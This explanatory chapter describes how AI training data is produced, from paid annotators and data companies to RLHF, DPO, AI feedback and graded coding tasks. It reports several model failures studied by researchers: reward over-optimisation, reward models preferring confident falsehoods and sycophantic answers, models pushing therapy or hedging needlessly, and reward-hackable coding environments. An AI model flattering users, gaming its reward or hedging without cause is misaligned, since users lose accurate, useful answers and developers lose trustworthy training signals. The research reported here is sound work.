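Volunteers can also produce demonstrations on a large scale. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages, playing both the user and the assistant. Models trained on the conversations consistently improved on standard benchmarks. The project gave researchers without OpenAI's budget a free, human-written collection, but its organisers had little control over who took part, and 89% of the contributors they surveyed were men.

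### What people write now

Models can write the prompts as well as the answers, as in Self-Instruct. *ALMA* (2024) used a version of that method to turn 5,000 prompts into 100 million unique ones. Common requests were over-represented, so the researchers sorted the prompts into a million groups by similarity. In each round of training, they chose, for example, 50,000 groups and took one unused prompt from each.

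Many recent methods combine human and machine work. For example, a model may write several answers to a human prompt, and the developers keep the best. People can then concentrate on the few examples that need more care. For the version of Llama 3 that understands images, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a small, highly selective set of examples in which people or Meta's best models had rewritten and checked every answer. Training on this set raised people's ratings of the model's answers without lowering its benchmark scores.

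Closed laboratories publish little about the demonstrations they buy, but the people who make them have described the work. One of the most detailed recent accounts is 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), the Chinese version of an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 data workers.

Some of these workers write "golden outputs", ideal answers to difficult professional requests, and the rubrics for grading other answers. Others explain every step that led to a golden output, in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. Developers also ask for "stumpers", requests that current models get wrong. A retail specialist tried to write one by asking models to build a dashboard for managing stock.

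The largest tasks simulate whole workplaces. Teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants get email accounts and calendars for an invented company, then produce a hundred or more documents about its business. In one case, the invented company was a mining firm considering a move into data centres. Another team uses the documents to devise tasks that models fail, and writes the correct answers.

This work requires specialists because models already do well on easier tasks, such as answering questions about sourdough, where almost any careful person could improve a bad answer. On harder tasks, such as financial forecasting, a plausible answer can contain a mistake that few people would find.

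### The companies in between

AI developers usually get these workers through data companies. Scale AI, founded in 2016, first became known for labelling images for self-driving cars. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of it for about $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Some of Meta's competitors then reduced their work with Scale, since a data supplier can learn a lot about its customers' plans. Surge AI, founded in 2020, reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. Workers may know these companies by the names of their platforms, which are Outlier for Scale and DataAnnotation for Surge.

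Mercor, founded in 2023, began by recruiting software engineers for technology companies. The Information reported in July 2026, citing financial documents, that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop AI models. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

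Contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 33% in the second quarter. The company expects it to reach 46% next year and 56% in 2030. At 56%, contractors would receive at most 44% of revenue.

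Mercor has continued to grow. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that by the end of October Mercor was taking in money at a rate of $3 billion a year. In November, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion and wrote that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

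Far fewer of them are working at any one time. Mercor told the investigation's reporter that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $930 a week each. Mercor claimed an average rate of $95 an hour in 2025 (*Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*). At that rate, $930 would be about ten hours of work, so a contractor can have a high hourly rate and still earn a modest income.

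Mercor depends on a small number of customers, which makes its contractors' work less secure too. After a security breach in March 2026, Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. Mercor is looking for more customers, who may include Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. It also faces newer competitors, such as micro1 and the graduate jobs site Handshake.

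### Pay and conditions

Pay ranges from under $2 to several hundred dollars an hour. The figures come from news reports, a worker survey, job advertisements and Mercor itself, so they show a range but not a trend.

| Work | Date | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling abusive text in Kenya | 2021–22 | About $1.32 to $2, after tax |
| Data work in the United States | 2025 | $15 (median in one survey) |
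| Mercor contractors | 2025 | $95 (average claimed by the company) |
| Legal work, as advertised | October 2026 | $400 |

*Time* magazine reported the Kenyan figures in January 2023. Workers at Sama, an outsourcing company, had labelled passages describing child abuse, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could train a classifier to detect such text. Some told *Time* they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift and the work had harmed their mental health. Sama disputed this, saying workers labelled 70 passages a shift, could earn up to $3.74 an hour and had access to counselling. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. In July 2023, four former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate.

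In 2023, *The Washington Post* interviewed 36 people in the Philippines who had worked for Remotasks, another of Scale's platforms. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled their pay. Scale said such problems were very rare. In March 2024, Remotasks shut out workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan with little warning.

The $15 median comes from a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity. Respondents had a median of 29 paid hours a week, which would give about $22,600 a year. They weren't a random sample, and the survey covered several kinds of data work.

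Specialists can earn much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives $400 as the advertised hourly rate for lawyers, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 an hour or more. Bianet also describes the work as precarious, as did many of the people interviewed for the investigation 凤凰网 published.

One of them, a former content marketer called Katya in the investigation, joined a Mercor project writing prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria. She liked it and had started saving for a flat. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. On a later project, she had to do harder work in the same time for $8 an hour less. Almost every worker interviewed said that the demands grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank.

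Software called Insightful recorded the computer activity of Chris, a television writer, while he worked. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. He was so afraid of losing his place that he read instructions with the timer off and finished slow tasks unpaid. Data companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and catch cheating, particularly the use of chatbots.

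Contractors often don't know whose model they are training. Managers call the developer "the client" and refer to projects by code names, and contracts forbid workers who discover the client's identity from revealing it, even to colleagues. Some workers substitute their own code names in public forums, such as "Poe" for a project named Raven. Secrecy protects the developer's plans, but it can make unclear instructions harder for annotators to interpret when they don't know what the data is for.

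Interviews can't show how common bad conditions are, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors were more positive in an anonymous survey, generally saying that they enjoyed the work and that the pay was fair, though some found the tasks repetitive. But only 19 of about 40 replied, and their employer ran the survey. They could also ask OpenAI's researchers questions in a shared chat room, which gave them better access to the developer than many contractors have today.

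US workers have taken some of these complaints to court. In lawsuits filed in late 2024 and early 2025, former contractors accused Scale of treating them as self-employed when they should have been employees, underpaying them, and exposing them to disturbing material without enough protection. Scale denied wrongdoing and said it warned workers about sensitive content, let them opt out, and offered health programmes. Surge faced a similar lawsuit over employment status in May 2025. Several class actions followed Mercor's data breach, which may have exposed contractors' personal information.

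### Checking the work

Data companies can hide test items, tasks with known answers, among an annotator's ordinary work. But the results of a short test can easily be misleading. Suppose an annotator has to get at least eight of ten test items right. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, but someone who is right only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance. Longer tests separate the two better, but the company then pays for more answers it already has.

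A company can also give the same task to several people and see whether they agree. Simple agreement rates can look better than they are. Suppose two annotators each accept 80% of answers and agree on 80% of them. If they had decided at random, they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for an expected agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

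kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even real agreement doesn't prove that annotators are good at the task, because they can share a mistaken preference, such as a liking for longer answers. When OpenAI had people compare answers, its screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

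Overlap is less useful for demonstrations because two excellent answers may have hardly a sentence in common, so someone has to read them to judge their quality. OpenAssistant's volunteers gave 461,292 quality ratings, nearly three per message. At Mercor, other contractors review completed tasks, and some grade the rubrics that others have written. Extra reviewers catch many slips, but they all work from the same instructions, and if those set the wrong criteria, every reviewer may approve a bad result.

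### Annotators who use chatbots

Customers who pay for human writing may receive text written by a chatbot. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They used a classifier to detect machine-written summaries and recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

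In a follow-up study, about 30% of workers used a chatbot when the researchers gave no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The workers were writing summaries, which chatbots are particularly good at, so the rates may be lower for other tasks. The study also predates the current market for specialists, who earn more but often face strict time limits.

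Developers deliberately use a lot of text from chatbots, and it isn't necessarily bad. The follow-up study found that summaries written with a model's help were high in quality but more alike. The problem is that a developer buying annotators' work doesn't know when a chatbot wrote it, so it may treat an answer as an independent human check on its model when another model wrote the answer. If the annotator used a competitor's chatbot, the developer may also train on text that the competitor's terms forbid it to use.

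The data companies in the investigation all ban chatbots, and their staff describe filtering out machine-written work as a constant struggle. Detectors also make mistakes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 annotators use a chatbot, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 240 people who used a chatbot and 35 who didn't. A company that dismisses everyone flagged will lose 35 honest workers and keep 60 people who broke the rule.

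Tight deadlines add to the temptation. The retail specialist who was trying to stump models at first had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. She began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompts too hard for them. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, make it sound more human. She had switched Insightful off, so it didn't record any of this.

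## How do human preferences become a training signal?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers collect these labels partly because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to demonstrate or to define in code. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. Software fitted a scoring function to their choices and trained the robot to earn high scores. The comparisons took about an hour of human time. Developers of language models later adopted the same basic method.

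### What an annotator sees

For *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, and chose the better one even if they could barely tell them apart. They then marked how large the difference was. On safety tasks they also noted which answers were safe. An invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "There's a spot of mould on my loaf. Can I cut it off and eat the rest?" |
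| Answer A | "No. Mould can spread through soft bread where you can't see it, so throw the loaf away." |
| Answer B | "Yes. Cut off the green part and the rest is fine." |
| Choice | A |
| Difference | Significantly better (the other options are "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better or unsure") |
| Safety | Only the chosen answer is safe |

In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe, so the label recorded only which unsafe answer was preferable.

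Anthropic's interface worked as a chat. After each message, the crowdworker saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered 11 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked the four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking is efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The 33,207 training prompts therefore gave OpenAI between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before it dropped the ties.

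### From choices to scores

A person's choice between two answers shows which one they prefer, but not how good either one is. Developers therefore train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They usually start with a language model and replace its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number.

To connect scores with choices, they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose each answer has a positive strength w, and A's chance of beating B is its share of their combined strength:

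P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

An answer of strength 3 would then beat an answer of strength 1 three times out of four. Scores are easier to train if they can also be negative, so developers write each strength as exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

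Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 69% of the time. As in pretraining, the penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Choosing B also has more than twice the effect on the scores, because the size of the correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected.

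Only the differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding 100 to every score would change none of them, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Elo ratings in chess have the same property, and a difference of 0.8 between scores corresponds to about 139 Elo points.

The basic formula assumes that people almost never pick the worse answer when the other is much better. Because people sometimes click the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person had answered at random. Developers differ in how they use the strength of a preference. Meta trained its reward model to leave a wider gap between the scores of answers that annotators had marked as very different. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest equally.

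### Training against the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these new answers, so a limited set of human choices can guide a much larger amount of training.

The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model moves away from its starting point:

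reward = score − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model now gives the answer and the probability it gave before this stage. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. If training has made an answer 22,000 times as likely, the logarithm is about 10 and the penalty is 0.2, which reduces a score of 1.2 to 1.0.

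In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI had already tested what happens when this penalty is too weak. It trained models to summarise Reddit posts and varied how strongly the training pushed them towards high scores from the reward model. People liked the summaries better after light training. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the results less and less. Eventually, people tended to consider the higher-scoring summaries worse.

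*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic tested for this problem without collecting new labels. The researchers divided their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot to score highly on one reward model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed at first, but the second model's scores later fell below the first's. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

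Fresh labels also help because a chatbot's answers change as it improves. Anthropic and Meta both collected comparisons of their latest models' answers and used them to retrain their reward models, sometimes about weekly.

Meta used a simpler method for the first few versions of Llama 2's chat model. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained it to imitate the highest-scoring one. Meta also kept separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and gave the safety score priority when an answer looked dangerous. At the threshold Meta chose, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of all unsafe answers.

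The design of the comparison task can affect a model in unexpected ways. For its harmlessness data, Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke bad replies and choose the more harmful reply in each pair. The model could learn what to avoid from these labels, but the data included few thoughtful responses to harmful requests. Some of the resulting models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead.

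### How DPO skips the reward model

In RLHF, developers train a reward model, then generate and score new answers throughout the language model's training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that they could instead train the language model directly on the labelled pairs. The method, DPO, follows from the RLHF reward in three steps.

1. For any set of scores, the model that earns the highest average reward after the penalty has a known form. It gives each answer a probability of p_old × exp(r/β) / Z, where p_old is the starting model's probability and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.
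2. Rearranging this formula gives the score in terms of the probabilities: r = β × ln(p_new / p_old) + β × ln Z.
3. Z would be impossible to compute in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other.

What remains is

P(A beats B) = σ(β × ln(p_new(A) / p_old(A)) − β × ln(p_new(B) / p_old(B)))

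and the loss is again −ln of the probability given to the annotator's choice. At the start, p_new equals p_old for both answers, so the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. The prediction rises to 53%, and if the annotator preferred A, the loss falls to 0.63.

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with larger changes for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could start to produce nonsense. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at summarising, holding a simple dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text. It is also much simpler to run, but basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, whereas a reward model can score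 new answers as the chatbot changes.

### From human choices to constructed pairs

Preference datasets grew quickly after 2017, and developers have since replaced many of the human choices with automatic ones.

| Project | Year | What decided the label | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 2017 | Contractors | About 700 comparisons a task |
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | 2020 | Contractors | Up to 64,000 comparisons |
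| InstructGPT | 2022 | Contractors | 33,207 prompts with ranked answers |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 2022 | Crowdworkers | About 162,000 comparisons |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Annotators from data vendors | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2025 | The size of the model that wrote each answer, or a GPT model's judgment | About 260,000 pairs |

Early developers also used preferences that people had expressed for other reasons. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic first trained its reward models on material from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with community votes as the signal. Meta added about 1.5 million public comparisons, more than a million of them from Stack Exchange, to its own.

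For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used DPO with pairs of answers that no person had compared. In many pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model with about a fiftieth as many weights. The team assumed that the larger model's answer was better. Imitating the larger model's reasoning had made Olmo 3 worse, but training on the contrast between the two models improved it. They favour the explanation that the difference between the answers matters more than the quality of either one.

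Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, also used pairs in which a GPT model had judged several answers. The first attempt brought no gain over the team's older data. Most of the candidate answers came from strong models, so the winner and the loser were too similar. The team then made sure that weak models were always among the candidates and used the worst answer as the rejected one. These are the average scores on a set of benchmarks:

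| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| GPT-judged pairs, first attempt | 55.4 |
| GPT-judged pairs with weaker rejected answers | 57.4 |
| Large model's answer against small model's | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 |

Scores on a chat test and a logic test stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, so the team treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

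These pairs contain little information about what people want, though developers still call them preference data. They work well for mathematics and code, where a larger model's answer is usually better. They are less useful for deciding how blunt an answer should be or when a chatbot should refuse.

### When annotators disagree

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. In the early projects, people agreed more often than that, but far from always.

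| People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's labellers and researchers, on summaries | 77% |
| OpenAI's researchers with each other, on summaries | 73% |
| InstructGPT's contractors with each other | 73% |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 63% |

OpenAI gave its summary labellers detailed training and regular feedback. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers by the quality of their writing and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. This may explain some of the gap, though the tasks also differed.

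A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on how close the answers are in quality. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of annotators' choices when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 55% when they had marked the difference as negligible. Its average accuracy of 63% is therefore better than it looks, because mistakes on nearly equal answers do little harm.

Other disagreements come from real differences in taste. Suppose 70% of people prefer a short answer to a question and 30% prefer a detailed one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model would learn the same difference if everyone preferred the short answer but picked the detailed one by mistake 30% of the time, so the scores can't show whether annotators had different tastes or made errors.

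Training can then exaggerate the majority's view. Under the formula behind DPO, ideal training multiplies the odds of the short answer by exp(0.85/β), which is nearly 5,000 when β is 0.1. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the model would give the detailed one about once in 5,000 times, although 30% of people preferred it. Real training usually stops well before this point, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

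To find the questions that divide people, developers would need several people to label each comparison. OpenAI usually paid for only one label, to save money. To test whether its reward models had merely learned the habits of particular contractors, it trained them on labels from four groups of contractors and had them predict the choices of a fifth. Their accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training groups, so they had learned preferences that the contractors shared. But all five groups came from the same small team, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public prefers.

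### Length, confidence and flattery

People often prefer longer answers, sometimes for good reason. OpenAI's summarising models learned to write longer summaries, and controlling for length reduced their lead over human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points. The reward model was more biased towards length than the labellers were. When people improved a summary and also shortened it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone could reproduce much of the improvement usually credited to RLHF.

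Automatic labels have the same problem, because larger models write longer answers, which GPT judges tend to favour. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, the preferred answer was longer by more than 500 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This made the model more concise but lowered its scores on mathematics tests. The smaller Olmo 3 model still performed better after the final stage of training, perhaps because it had learned to use a limited number of tokens efficiently.

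A reward model can score a confident false answer above an honest admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers wrote two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One apologised for not knowing the answer, and the other gave a fluent explanation with false numbers, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward model scored the false explanation much higher. It had been trained only on text from models, so this human-written example was unfamiliar, but the crowdworkers showed a similar weakness. They often chose replies containing web addresses that didn't work, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful.

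Correcting for overconfidence can make a model hedge too much. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged excessively. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

A third bias is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed some of Anthropic's human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the user's mistake above a brief correct answer 95% of the time. Correct answers that also explained the mistake did much better, but on the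 hardest misconceptions they still scored below the sycophantic ones almost half the time.

Human labels may not be the only cause of sycophancy, since models can also learn to agree with people from ordinary text. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google found that models became less likely to adopt a user's view after a little training on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. Developers can also ask annotators to check facts before choosing, but this is slower and often requires an expert.

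### Letting a model judge

In AI feedback, a model compares the answers, usually by following written instructions. The best-known early version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. Its "constitution" was a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. The method has two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
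2. The trained model writes pairs of answers. Another model reads a principle and picks the answer that fits it better, and these choices help train a reward model.

The label can include the judge's uncertainty. If the judge gives A a 0.8 probability of winning, the developers can use 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B as the label instead of treating A as the certain winner. With the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 from the earlier example, the loss is 0.8 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 1.17, or 0.53.

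People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained only on human preferences, and it was more willing to explain its objections to requests. Written principles are also easier to inspect and revise than thousands of individual choices. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves most of the judgment to the model, which learned its idea of harm from its training data.

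Later documents are much more detailed. In 2024, OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. That December it described a training method called deliberative alignment, in which a judge model scores answers against the relevant safety rules. The people who write such documents can influence far more labels than any one annotator.

AI feedback has performed fairly well in studies that compare it with human feedback. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained summarising models on AI labels and on human labels. People preferred the AI-feedback model to a baseline trained without preference feedback 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model to the same baseline 73% of the time. They liked the two feedback-trained models equally when comparing them directly. AI feedback did better than human feedback at training models for harmless dialogue.

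*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared human and AI judges of how well chatbots support users' control over their own decisions. 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 replies, with about five people assessing each reply. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score at 0.58. Individual crowdworkers agreed with the other people who assessed the same replies at an average of 0.32. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they examined its disagreements with the crowdworkers.

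Language models used as judges are less accurate when two answers are close in quality. In Meta's 2023 tests, GPT-4 predicted which answer annotators would find more helpful 59% of the time, compared with 63% for the reward model Meta had trained on such choices. Current judges are much stronger, but they may share the biases of the models they assess. They can also favour whichever answer comes first, which developers can detect by reversing the order and asking again. Even a judge that predicts the average human score very well doesn't represent people whose views differ from the average.

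### Whose preferences?

Small groups of people produced the early datasets. Among the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. At one stage, roughly 20 US-based crowdworkers had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data.

The training signal also reflects the preferences of people other than the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled unclear cases, while its customers supplied most of the prompts for the comparisons. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe the result as alignment with a particular group of people, and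 do not claim that this was the right group.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released the PRISM dataset in 2024 to show how preferences vary. It contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants described their backgrounds and values, talked to the models about subjects they chose, and rated the answers. Because the dataset links each rating to a person, researchers can test how the choice of raters changes the results. Kirk and colleagues found that different groups could produce different rankings of the models. However, almost all the conversations were in English.

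Community Alignment, a 2025 project led by researchers at Meta, collected almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. In a survey of 15,000 people, preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. If both answers in a comparison express similar values, a person who wants something else can't express that preference, and recruiting more annotators doesn't solve the problem. The researchers therefore deliberately generated sets of differing answers.

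The public can also help write the principles for AI feedback. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Roughly half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

Developers have to decide what to do when people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when an answer particularly affects them, or training models that can adapt to different groups' preferences. Both approaches would represent some people better than averaging everyone's preferences does. But a developer would have to choose which groups to recognise, and an answer written to suit one group can still affect everyone else.

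## How are tasks with checkable answers made?

For some requests, a program can check whether an answer is right, so nobody has to say which answer they prefer. The grader may be a stored answer, a set of software tests or another model that follows a written rubric. When a program does the checking, developers call this training method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### One mathematics problem

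The earlier dough problem has 500 grams of flour and 65% of that weight in water. To grade it, the grader needs the correct answer, 325, and a way to find the model's final answer, such as instructing the model to put it in a box. The grader should also accept equivalent forms. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues compared answers using SymPy, an algebra program that can check that 650/2 equals 325.

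Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and two of them end in 325. Those two get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. In a popular method called GRPO, the software then compares each attempt with the whole group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The software makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. It doesn't check the working, so an attempt that reaches the right answer because two mistakes cancel out gets the full reward.

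If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and a useful problem can become too easy as training goes on.

### How the method became prominent

OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning, but the company published few details. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described a method other developers could follow. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, on graded tasks directly after pretraining, without using demonstrations first. The model received rewards for correct final answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer.

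At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. The attempts also became longer, and the model began to recheck its work. Nobody had written examples of rechecking for it to imitate in this training, although its pretraining text probably contained many.

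R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, people rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.

DeepSeek also needed tests for 7,655 programming problems from two contest sites, which don't publish their tests. One of its models wrote programs to generate test cases. The team discarded any test that a correct submission failed, then selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

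### One software task

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers build training tasks from public records of software faults and fixes. The 500 problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified were made in much the same way. One of them comes from the web framework Django, which once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Someone reported the fault, and a programmer fixed it by changing the end of one search pattern.

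They restore the project to its state before the fix and give the model the report, but hide the tests. The model can read files, edit them and run commands. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that the grader runs when the model finishes. The first set fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. In this case, a test would submit a username with a line break at the end and check that the project rejects it. The second set passes before and after the fix, and checks that the model hasn't broken anything else. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test, and the training software then compares it with other attempts, as in the mathematics example.

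Developers can also make a task by inserting a bug into working code. Each task in SWE-smith, an open collection that Rajan (2026) examines in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, is made this way. The known fix is to undo the change, and a model writes the bug report.

People created much of this material before anyone thought of using it for training. Programmers wrote the bug reports, fixes and tests to maintain their software. Language model developers choose the projects and set up the graders. After that, the model's attempts, the scoring and the updates to the model's weights are automatic.

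### Olmo 3's task set

The reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained on 104,869 graded tasks, mostly from existing open collections.

| Type | Tasks | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | Compares the final answer with a known one |
| Precise instructions | 30,186 | Uses code to check up to five constraints, such as a word limit |
| Programming | 23,110 | Runs tests |
| General chat | 21,387 | A Qwen model gives a score from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer to compare |

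Some of the programming collections had no suitable tests, so models rewrote the problems, solved them and wrote tests. The team kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed. This filter catches careless errors, but it keeps a wrong solution if the tests are based on the same misunderstanding of the problem.

To remove easy tasks, the team had the smaller Olmo 3 model try each one eight times before this stage of training, and dropped those it solved at least six times. The chat tasks included conversations from a public chatbot, many of them role-play. One character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in a draft set of 57,819 examples, so the team limited each character to ten appearances.

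Generating the attempts takes most of the computing. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about five times as much as adjusting the weights.

### Rubrics for open-ended work

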